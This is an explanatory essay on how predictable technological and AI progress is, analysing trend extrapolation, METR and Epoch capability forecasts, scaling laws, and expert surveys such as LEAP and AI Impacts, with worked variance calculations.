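The first term is irreducible within the model, because no record of past values contains information about future shocks. The second comes from estimating the drift, and it shrinks as the history gets longer. With five years of history, the formula gives these values:

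| Lead time | Future shocks | Estimating the drift | Total variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 s² | 0.2 s² | 1.2 s² | 1.1 s |
| 5 years | 5 s² | 5 s² | 10 s² | 3.2 s |
| 10 years | 10 s² | 20 s² | 30 s² | 5.5 s |

The irreducible share of the error variance falls from five-sixths for a one-year forecast to a third for a ten-year forecast. Using 20 years of history instead of five would reduce the ten-year variance from 30 s² to 15 s², but no amount of history would bring it below 10 s².

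The ceiling, or the largest share of variance a forecast can explain, can rise with lead time even as forecast errors grow. Suppose an analyst picks a technology at random from a group whose drifts vary with a standard deviation of s, and whose yearly shocks have the same standard deviation. The variance in the change over h years is then h²s² from the different drifts plus hs² from the shocks. The best forecast from five years of history can explain 42% of this variance one year ahead, 69% five years ahead and 76% ten years ahead, because the gaps between fast and slow technologies grow faster than the forecast errors. For a single technology whose drift is already known, the ceiling is zero at every lead time, because all the remaining variance comes from unpredictable shocks.

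Other models give very different limits. If shocks are temporary and the quantity keeps returning to a fixed trend line, the forecast error hardly grows with lead time once the forecaster knows the line well. A short history is rarely enough to tell which model is right.

### A test on 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of existing technologies. They began with yearly data on 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology and each possible starting year, they calculated the average change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

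To combine the technologies, they divided each error by the estimated size of that technology's yearly shocks. Five yearly changes give only a rough estimate of that size, and an estimate that is too low makes the ratio very large. With T yearly changes, the average squared ratio should therefore be (T − 1)/(T − 3) times what the formula gives, or twice as high when T is 5.

The squared errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted, even after this adjustment. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to correlation between shocks. If good years for a technology tend to follow other good years, the shocks cancel out less and add up to a larger total. They modelled this by letting 0.63 of each year's shock carry over into the next year, which nearly doubles the variance over long periods. The predicted errors then matched the actual ones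 at all 20 lead times, within the range expected from chance.

They chose 0.63 to make the errors match, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Averaging the correlations estimated from individual technologies gave 0.25 instead, which fitted the distribution of errors badly. The agreement is still some evidence, because a single number had to fit 20 lead times at once, and there might have been no value that did.

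When shocks are correlated, this year's shock helps predict next year's. But when Farmer and Lafond used the correlation in their forecasts, the errors fell by only a few percent, even one year ahead. Using a longer history helped more. As the history grew from four yearly changes to 16, the errors fell roughly as expected if each technology's drift stays the same.

A forecast can be useful even if its errors are large. The natural logarithm of transistor costs fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with shocks of 0.24. Over ten years, that trend reduces the cost by a factor of about 150, while independent shocks of that size would typically change it by a factor of about 2. For solar panels, the average fall was 0.10 and the shocks were 0.15, so the factors are 2.7 and 1.6. The direction of solar prices was therefore less certain, and Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5% that panels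 would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The choice of technologies makes progress look more predictable than it was at the time. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, and they decided which to drop using the full record, which an early investor in nuclear power did not have. But some of the data were poor. For example, the price of a television does not show how much its picture has improved. Farmer and Lafond expect better data to give smaller errors, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what forecasters could achieve.

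Forecasters can also use data other than past costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend the trend in costs over time with forecasts based on how much of a product companies have made. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. That would happen if most of the error came from shocks that neither kind of data could reveal, though other data, such as patents or research spending, might have helped predict some of them.

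### Forecasting the Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasts of the Epoch index have been very accurate or badly wrong, depending on the starting date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Adding 15 points a year from there gives about 166 for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167.

In April 2024 the best model was GPT-4 Turbo, with a score of 127.6. Epoch AI's account implies that the index had been rising by about 8 points a year. Extending that rate to September 2026 gives a score of about 147, which is 20 points too low, or 16 months of progress at the later rate. A forecaster who relied only on the previous 13 months, when the best score rose by 1.4 points, would have predicted 131.

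These starting points were chosen with hindsight. April 2024 is when Epoch AI's two lines meet, which makes it an especially bad time to extend the old rate, while August 2025 falls within a long stretch of steady progress. The rate of 15 points a year also comes from data that run four months past the release of GPT-5. Using only earlier models, a forecaster in August 2025 could have calculated 9.9 points a year since March 2023 and predicted 161, or 14.8 points a year since September 2024 and predicted 166. She would have needed to know that the faster pace would last to choose correctly between them.

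It is still hard to tell exactly when progress sped up and by how much. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date, and estimates that the later rate was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break. *General capability* notes that modelling assumptions determine how much ability a point on the index represents, so the size of the change also depends on the scale.

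In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year from September 2024. Its 90% prediction interval for 3 September 2026 was 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score fell inside that interval, but the last record-setting model in the data had come out only three months earlier.

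The prediction interval is narrow because it assumes that future scores will scatter around the same line. On 1 January 2027, almost seven months after the last record, it extends about 5 points to either side. A random walk would give a much wider interval. From March 2022 to March 2026, the best score rose by roughly 7, 1, 16 and 16 points in successive years, and these gains have a standard deviation of about 7 points. A random walk based on these gains gives a 90% interval that extends about 14 points to either side over the same seven months, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from only four numbers.

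The intervals differ because they treat the slow year to March 2024 differently. Epoch AI's model attributes that year to an earlier kind of AI model and gives it no bearing on future gains, while the random walk treats it as bad luck that could happen again. Four yearly gains are too few to decide between these explanations, so the index's history gives no firm upper bound on how predictable the index is.

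Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses hindcasting to compare eight possible curves on four measures of AI capability, at lead times of up to 12 months. The measures are the Epoch index, METR's task horizon, an index of mathematics scores, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems.

For the first three measures, the most accurate curve overall had separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may have stayed steady because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training models for, but the benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. On each of the three measures that sped up, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best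 one. These include an exponential curve and one that reaches infinity at a finite date, so their forecasts can be similar for the next six months but very different for the next five years.

This test gives its curves an advantage that forecasters didn't have. Epoch AI fits each curve only to early data, but it chose the curves in 2026, when everybody knew that reasoning models had changed the pace of progress. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because nobody had released one yet.

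### How the data window changes METR's forecasts

METR's estimates of how quickly the task horizon doubles depend on which models it includes. In January 2026, METR gave a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The table extends each rate for two years, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

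| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold | about 1,600 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two weeks of work to about 40 weeks, at 40 hours a week. METR's confidence intervals don't cover this range. For models since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both 89 and 196 days. The intervals don't allow for a change in the pace of progress.

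The growth estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which implies 21-fold growth in two years, compared with 48-fold on the newer set. The newer set lowered the measured horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend over the same period steeper.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes how quickly such a forecast can go out of date. When she made her forecasts, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

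One new model is not enough to show which doubling time is right. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Opus 4.5. At the three rates, the horizon would have grown to about 7, 8 or 9 hours by then. METR measured 12 hours, which is closest to the fastest rate's 9 hours, but its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours includes all three projections.

Waiting longer would separate the forecasts, but the test would start to become unreliable at about the time the difference became clear. After about 160 days, the slowest and fastest rates differ by one doubling, which is twice the standard error of about half a doubling for a single measurement like the one for Opus 4.5. But at the fastest rate, the horizon would exceed 16 hours in about 140 days, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

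The technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied give a rough idea of how uncertain a two-year forecast should be. Those that improved faster tended to have larger yearly shocks, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in logarithms. For a doubling time of 196 days, the standard deviation would be about 1.0. With six years of history, the random-walk formula then gives a typical error of 1.6 two years ahead, or a factor of about 5 in either direction. Growth of 300-fold instead of 13-fold would be a miss of 1.9 typical errors, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

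This calculation applies the relationship beyond the data it came from. Those data cover costs, not task horizons, and the task horizon has improved faster than even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies. Still, the calculation suggests that a forecaster who extends the long-run trend should not be surprised to be off by a factor of 5 after two years.

### Predicting task scores from training resources

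A trend over time doesn't include what developers do to produce progress. Scaling laws include some of this, because they are fitted relations between the resources used in training, such as computing power and data, and the resulting model's performance. They work best for predicting the loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are.

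Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict than averages. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the loss and the average score over many tasks follow smooth curves as models grow, but scores on individual tasks may rise, level off or fall. Averaging can hide a lot of irregularity. If forecasts for 66 tasks had independent errors of 10 points each, the error in the average score would be about 1.2 points.

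*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data to see how often the losses of small models predict the task scores of larger ones. Earlier work had found cases in which this relation becomes a straight line after a suitable transformation, but the paper found a close fit to such a line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely.

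The 39% is the share of cases that one simple kind of law fits, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the variance is predictable. Other methods may do better in the remaining cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a neural network to predict task scores using the loss on individual pieces of text instead of just the average. Across 66 tasks, it was on average 44% better at predicting accuracy than a standard S-shaped scaling law. Some of the standard law's error was therefore avoidable, because it came from using a rigid curve and discarding information by averaging the losses.

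The way a task is scored can also make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if it does all of them correctly. If it has an 85% chance of success on each step, independently of the others, it will solve the problem 20% of the time. At 90% per step, that rises to 35%, and at 95%, to 60%. A forecaster who is wrong by 5 points about the individual steps could be wrong by 25 points about the final score. Giving credit for each step would reduce this effect, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews research on scaling, reports that choosing the metric carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

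The same review describes a more dependable relation between a model's loss and its abilities, which holds across model sizes and designs as long as the pretraining data stay the same. When the data differ, the relation may not hold. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same amount of computing power can get different task scores if their pretraining data differ. A developer knows its next model's pretraining data and can test small models trained on the same data. Outsiders usually have to guess, so the limit on how accurately they can predict the model's scores is lower.

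Even the developer's forecast depends on a training plan. A scaling law predicts how well a model with given resources should perform, but not when anyone will build it. Suppose a law predicts a score to within 3 points when the resources are known, and uncertainty about next year's resources adds an independent error of 6 points. The total error is then about 6.7 points, and a perfect scaling law would reduce it only to 6.

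Developers may also find new ways to improve a model after pretraining. Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models. It notes that, at around the same time, developers began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after pretraining and more computing power when models answer questions. A law relating earlier models' scores to their pretraining loss could have been accurate for those models and still missed the effect of these changes.

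## Splitting expert forecasts into uncertainty and disagreement

A trend line through past scores leaves out much of what an expert knows, such as which training methods look promising and how many chips companies have ordered. If she forecasts a range instead of a single number, its width shows how uncertain she is. With ranges from many experts, an analyst can compare each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement among them. The same amount of individual uncertainty can go with very different limits on predictability, so the analyst can't treat it as the part of AI progress that nobody could predict.

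### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Each month the panel forecasts five or six quantities related to AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the results of the first three surveys. At least one of these surveys was completed by 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

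The institute wanted the people policymakers were most likely to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI and technology, contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. It also asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

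Some groups were more likely to respond than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for such differences, which barely changed the results.

The Forecasting Research Institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and it also awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The panel was still running in spring 2026, when the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and eighth surveys.

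For most quantities, such as a benchmark score or an amount of investment, panellists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. An expert whose 25th percentile is 9 thinks there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be below 9. Her 50th percentile is her median forecast, and she thinks the outcome is as likely to fall between her 25th and 75th percentiles as outside that range.

The scoring rule gives panellists a reason to report these numbers honestly. For the 25th percentile, it penalises each point by which a forecast is too high three times as much as each point by which it is too low. If a forecaster raises her number slightly, she loses three times as much when the outcome is lower as she gains when it is higher. Her expected loss and gain balance when she thinks the higher outcome is three times as likely, which is exactly when her number is her true 25th percentile. Murphy and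 colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can weaken this incentive, because a panellist who wants to win may do better with a more extreme forecast.

### From three percentiles to a pooled distribution

Three percentiles are not enough to calculate a variance, so Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, they use a beta distribution, which can peak in the middle of the range or lean towards either end. For quantities with only one limit, such as investment, which cannot fall below zero, they use a gamma distribution. They set each curve's two parameters numerically so that its percentiles are as close as possible to the expert's three numbers.

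They then average the experts' curves, using the survey weights, to get the pooled distribution. Its variance has two parts:

pooled variance = average own uncertainty + disagreement

Own uncertainty is the variance of one expert's curve, and disagreement is the variance of the experts' central forecasts, which here are the means of their curves. Suppose one expert expects a score of 20, another expects 40, and each has a standard deviation of 8. The average own uncertainty is 8², or 64. Both forecasts are 10 points from their average of 30, so the disagreement is 10², or 100. The pooled variance is the sum of the two, 164, and disagreement makes up 61% of it.

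Most of the measured uncertainty within each expert's forecast comes from the shape of the curve that Murphy and colleagues chose to fit. Half of an expert's probability lies below her 25th percentile or above her 75th, and she hasn't said how far beyond those points the outcome might fall. In a normal distribution, that outer half accounts for 93% of the variance. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

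### What the panel's forecasts show

Across all the forecasts for which experts gave percentiles, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. These figures exclude forecasts that consist of a single number, including the panel's forecasts of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that the wording of those forecasts also has problems.

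In one survey, experts forecast the share of US working hours that people would spend with help from generative AI. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. A quarter of experts gave a median forecast of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The table shows how the variance grows with lead time.

| End of year | Pooled standard deviation | Share from own uncertainty | Own uncertainty, as a standard deviation | Disagreement, as a standard deviation |
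|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.7 points | 65% | 4.6 points | 3.4 points |
| 2030 | 22 points | 53% | 16 points | 15 points |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two figures in each row. Experts are much less sure about 2030 than about 2025, but their disagreement grows even faster, so their own uncertainty makes up a smaller share of the total.

That share does not always fall with lead time. It is 53% for both the 2027 and 2030 forecasts of the percentage of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. It is 41% for the 2027 and 2030 forecasts of the percentage of new-drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, and 48% for the 2040 forecast. Experts disagree especially widely about these drug sales. For 2040, a quarter of them gave a median forecast of 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more.

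The panel also forecast the best score any AI model would achieve on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. The best score when the survey was written was 19%. The quartiles of the answers allow a rough estimate of the split between uncertainty and disagreement without fitted curves. The width of a typical expert's range (from the median 25th percentile to the median 75th) measures uncertainty, and the width of the middle half of the experts' median forecasts measures disagreement. If both spreads have roughly the same shape, their variances are proportional to the squares of these widths.

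| End of year | Median forecast | Typical expert's range | Middle half of median forecasts | Rough share from own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27–38% | 76% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 41–70% | 55% |
| 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 60–90% | 66% |

The same shortcut gives 45% for working hours in 2030, while the fitted curves give 53%. It matches the fitted figure for driverless cars in 2027 but is about 8 points too low for driverless cars in 2030 and drugs in 2040. It is only a rough guide, but it suggests that experts' own uncertainty outweighs the disagreement between them on FrontierMath at all three dates.

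### Why own uncertainty is not the unpredictable part

The split of the pooled variance closely resembles the formula behind the predictability ceiling, which also has two parts. One of them is the variance that remains after the forecaster has used all her information. If the experts' own uncertainty were that part, the panel's results would imply that about half of the variance in AI progress is unpredictable.

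However, the pooled variance measures the spread of beliefs, not outcomes. If every expert doubled the width of her range out of caution, the experts' own uncertainty would make up a larger share of the pooled variance, but AI progress would be no harder to predict. Even when experts state the right amount of uncertainty, the split is not enough to work out the ceiling. Two invented cases show this. In both, the outcome has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and the experts know this before they see any other evidence.

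In the first case, the experts have private clues. Each sees an estimate equal to the true outcome plus an error. The errors have a variance of 1 and are independent of one another and of the outcome. Half the variance of an estimate comes from the outcome and half from the error, so each expert's best forecast is half her estimate. Her own uncertainty is then 0.5. The experts' forecasts differ only because their errors differ. Halving an estimate divides the variance of its error by four, so the disagreement is 0.25.

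Anyone who could combine these forecasts would predict much better than a single expert. With many experts, the errors cancel and the average forecast is almost exactly half the true outcome, so doubling it gives almost exactly the outcome. The best combination of 10 experts' clues can explain 91% of the variance in outcomes, and with 100 experts this rises to 99%.

In the second case, the experts all know the same facts, which account for half of the variance. The other half comes from chance. They all make the same forecast, so there is no disagreement, and each expert's own uncertainty is 0.5. Combining their forecasts does not help, because they have nothing to learn from one another.

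| | Private clues | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disagreement | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of pooled variance from own uncertainty | 67% | 100% |
| Ceiling with one expert's information | 50% | 50% |
| Ceiling with all the experts' information | nearly 100% | 50% |

Own uncertainty is the same in both cases because it depends on what one expert knows. If that expert is calibrated, her own uncertainty correctly gives her ceiling as 50%. But the ceiling for someone with all the experts' information could be anywhere from 50% to almost 100%.

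### What a large disagreement suggests

Disagreement can show that something is wrong with the forecasts. In the case with private clues, let the variance of each expert's error be v instead of 1. The two parts of the pooled variance are then:

own uncertainty = v / (1 + v)

disagreement = v / (1 + v)²

Disagreement equals the experts' own uncertainty divided by 1 + v, so it is always the smaller of the two. Disagreement is 0.16 both when v is 4, where the experts know little and are cautious, and when v is 0.25, where they know a lot, but their own uncertainty is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Disagreement's share of the pooled variance is 1 / (2 + v), which approaches a half only as the experts' clues become perfect.

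This calculation assumes that experts are calibrated and start from the same prior, so they would all give the same probabilities without private clues. Under these assumptions, a disagreement share of 51% is impossible. Even the 47% share for working hours in 2030 would require a v of about 0.13, so that each expert could explain 89% of the variance on her own, which would be extraordinarily accurate for a forecast about five years ahead.

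The result does not depend on this particular example. For any set of forecasts and any outcome,

average squared error = disagreement + squared error of the average forecast

The second term cannot be negative, so the experts' average squared error is always at least as large as their disagreement. In the earlier example, two experts expected scores of 20 and 40, so their disagreement was 100. If the score is 36, their squared errors are 256 and 16, which average 136. If the score is 30, the average is 100, the lowest possible value. The experts' own uncertainty was only 64, so their average squared error will be larger than they expected, whatever the score is.

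That could be bad luck on one occasion, because even a calibrated forecaster sometimes misses by a lot. But over many forecasts, a calibrated expert's average squared error should match the variance she states. If the experts' disagreement still exceeds their own uncertainty on average, at least some of them are stating too little uncertainty.

Experts may disagree by more than their stated ranges allow because they are overconfident, or because they start from different assumptions. For example, one might assume that AI progress always slows as problems get harder, and another that more computing power will keep it going. Each expert's range could be wide enough if her own assumption were true, but the two assumptions can't both be true. The experts could therefore disagree this much even if each reasoned correctly from her assumption.

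The panel's 51% is too close to half to prove either explanation. It is an average over many forecasts whose disagreement shares vary. Several of these forecasts are for the same quantity at different dates, so they are not independent tests. Using different curves for the tails could also move the figure below 50%, and experts who misunderstand what they are forecasting would add to the disagreement.

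The forecasts for working hours give a better reason for suspicion. If the experts were calibrated, the expected squared error of their average forecast would equal their own uncertainty minus their disagreement. For 2030, that difference is 6% of the pooled variance, which implies a typical error of only 5.4 points for the average forecast, compared with 16 points for an individual expert. The experts' errors would have to cancel almost completely, which is unlikely because they read much of the same research and rely on the same few studies of how workers use AI.

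Different assumptions probably explain more of the disagreement than private information does. Murphy and colleagues gave all panellists the same background information and past data, and several panellists skip forecasts on which they have inside information. The written explanations also show experts drawing opposite conclusions from the same record, so they might still disagree after sharing all their data. On FrontierMath, one expert expected progress to accelerate because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve and FrontierMath scores were still on its lower half. Others thought the fastest progress was over and scores were approaching the flat top of the curve.

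The experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few of those differences were statistically significant.

The amount of disagreement also depends on who takes part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a contest with 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through social media posts and a newsletter from AI Digest. They tended to be early in their careers and to expect powerful AI fairly soon. A panel of only such people might disagree less than LEAP's experts because its members share more assumptions. Forecasters' own uncertainty would then make up a larger share of the pooled variance, even though AI progress would be just as predictable.

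### What would turn the split into a bound

The split could give a bound on predictability if there were evidence that the experts were calibrated. Their own uncertainty minus their disagreement would then be the expected squared error of their average forecast, and the irreducible error could be no larger. In the case with private clues, the difference is 0.25, so the ceiling on predictability must be at least 75%. In the case with shared knowledge, the difference is 0.5, so the ceiling must be at least 50%.

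Once outcomes are known, researchers can check calibration by seeing whether about half of them fall between the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles. This takes many separate outcomes, because 300 experts forecasting the same benchmark score will all be too low if a new method makes it jump. Outcomes can arrive quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's task horizon for the end of the year, and a new measurement came close to the median expert's figure before the survey had closed.

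Evidence about whether the experts' errors are independent would allow a more precise estimate. Suppose each expert again sees the outcome plus an error with a variance of 1, but part of the error is the same for everyone, perhaps because they all read the same misleading study. Combining the forecasts does not cancel the shared part, and it does not show up as disagreement.

| Share of the error variance that experts have in common | Own uncertainty | Disagreement | Ceiling with all the experts' information |
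|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | nearly 100% |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.125 | 67% |
| All | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

When calibrated experts disagree little, combining their forecasts may therefore add little accuracy. An analyst could estimate how much error the experts share by checking how often they missed in the same direction on earlier forecasts. Those forecasts would need to cover different areas of AI, since a single surprise could affect every mathematics benchmark at once.

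The squared error of the average forecast is smaller than the experts' average squared error by exactly the variance of their forecasts, which measures their disagreement. Averaging therefore reduces the error whenever the experts disagree, so an analyst who finds that it did has learned nothing new about how much information the experts had between them.

A more useful test is to move the average forecast further from the prior and see whether it improves. With private clues, each expert is cautious because she has only one clue, so the average is too cautious given all their clues combined. Doubling its distance from the prior reduces the squared error from about 0.25 to almost zero. With shared knowledge, the average already reflects all of it, and doubling the distance raises the squared error from 0.5 to 1. If moving the average further from the prior consistently improved new forecasts,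 that would be good evidence that the experts had separate pieces of information and that the ceiling on predictability was higher than any of them could reach alone.

The test also shows why the pooled distribution is not always the best forecast, a point Murphy and colleagues make by citing earlier work on calibrated forecasters. With private clues, the pooled distribution has a variance of 0.75, but the squared error of its central forecast averages about 0.25. The distribution is much too wide, even though every expert's own range is exactly right. An analyst who treated its width as the uncertainty about the outcome would greatly underestimate how predictable the outcome was.

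Calibration, independent errors and gains from pooling can all raise the lower bound on how predictable AI progress can be, but none of them gives an upper bound on how well people outside the panel could predict it. In the case with shared knowledge, the half of the variance that comes from chance could instead come from a training run whose result only one company knows. Every test on the experts' answers would give the same result, but an employee of that company could predict the outcome perfectly.

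## Errors that come from the survey

Experts' answers depend on how a survey presents its questions as well as on what the experts know about AI. Wording, carelessness and misunderstanding can make two experts seem to disagree when they hold the same view. The curve an analyst fits to the answers and the method used to average them can also change the result.

These errors can make an estimate of the predictability ceiling too high or too low. If experts are calibrated, the irreducible error is at most their own uncertainty minus their disagreement. Errors that add to the disagreement shrink that difference and make the ceiling look too high, while errors that make experts look less sure than they are have the opposite effect. Once outcomes are known, an analyst can instead estimate the ceiling from the accuracy of the forecasts. Careless answers then make it look too low because they reduce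 that accuracy.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from 2023, in which different random groups answered two versions of one question. The first version asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both versions, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

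The forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be earlier than the first or about the same.

The fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, shows a similar gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the survey's dates as 2042 and 2098.

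| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Wait for occupations ÷ wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap, measured in years, has nearly halved, but only because respondents now expect both dates to come sooner. They still expect to wait about four times as long for occupations as for tasks.

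Nobody knows why. Grace and colleagues point out that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question also came after several others about particular jobs, including one that asked for a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of a hard case first may have led respondents to choose a later date. Some may also have answered about adoption, although the question told them not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake when it describes the occupations estimate as requiring "economic deployment".

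The raw answers allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement the wording adds. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists them for respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance. The median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years and from 20 to 200. Because a few answers are very large, it is better to work with logarithms. If these follow a normal distribution, the variance within the two groups averages about 1.07. Pooling equal numbers from each group adds the square of half the distance between the medians:

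(½ × ln(70/20))² = 0.39

The wording then accounts for 0.39 out of 1.46, or about 27% of the disagreement. An analyst who pooled the answers would mistake this for a difference in beliefs, even though respondents were assigned their question at random. Wording may contribute less than this, because the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable, as Grace and colleagues accept, and some respondents may have thought that the two events would come at different times.

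### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of an event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that the event would happen within fixed periods, which for tasks were 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date for tasks was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. By the same method as before, this difference would make up about 12% of the disagreement about tasks if the answers in both groups were equally spread out.

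*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in a 2019 survey. It reports that respondents who gave years had 57% shorter timelines, but its regression coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 43%. Neither survey shows which form of answer is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives both forms equal weight.

Estimates of very small probabilities can depend even more on the form of the answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the institute's 2023 study of human extinction. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

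If every respondent sees the same question wording, it may shift all their answers in the same direction, and the disagreement among them will not reflect that shift.

### Asking the same people again

Researchers can measure inconsistency by asking the same people the same question twice. A little over three years after AI Impacts' 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered it. They received 84 responses and could match 49 to the same person's earlier forecasts.

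The year by which the group gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift can't be due to the wording, which had not changed, but it could be due to chance, because the difference was not statistically significant. When the two forms of answer were tested separately, the p-value for the change was 0.03 among those who gave probabilities and 0.86 among those who gave years. Even if nobody's views had changed, two independent tests would have about a 6% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or less.

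A 14-year shift in the group's date does not reveal how far individuals moved. It could mean that everyone moved by 14 years, or that many people moved by 40 years in one direction and almost as many moved by 40 in the other. Even a record of each person's movement would not separate real updating from inconsistency after three years. If updates and slips are independent,

variance of the change = variance of real updates + 2 × variance of inconsistency

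Inconsistency counts twice in the variance of the change because both answers contain it. If the answers were given two weeks apart, with no important news in between, the updates would be close to zero, and halving the variance of the change would give the variance from inconsistency in a single answer. After three years, the variance of the updates and the variance from inconsistency are both unknown, so one equation can't determine them.

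The 50% date from Zhang and colleagues' main sample of 289 newly contacted researchers was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when they analysed it in the same way. But the new researchers were forecasting an easier target, in which machines had to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than outperform people at every task. If views had stayed the same, the easier target should have produced an earlier date. The two dates may be close because the change in wording offset a change in views.

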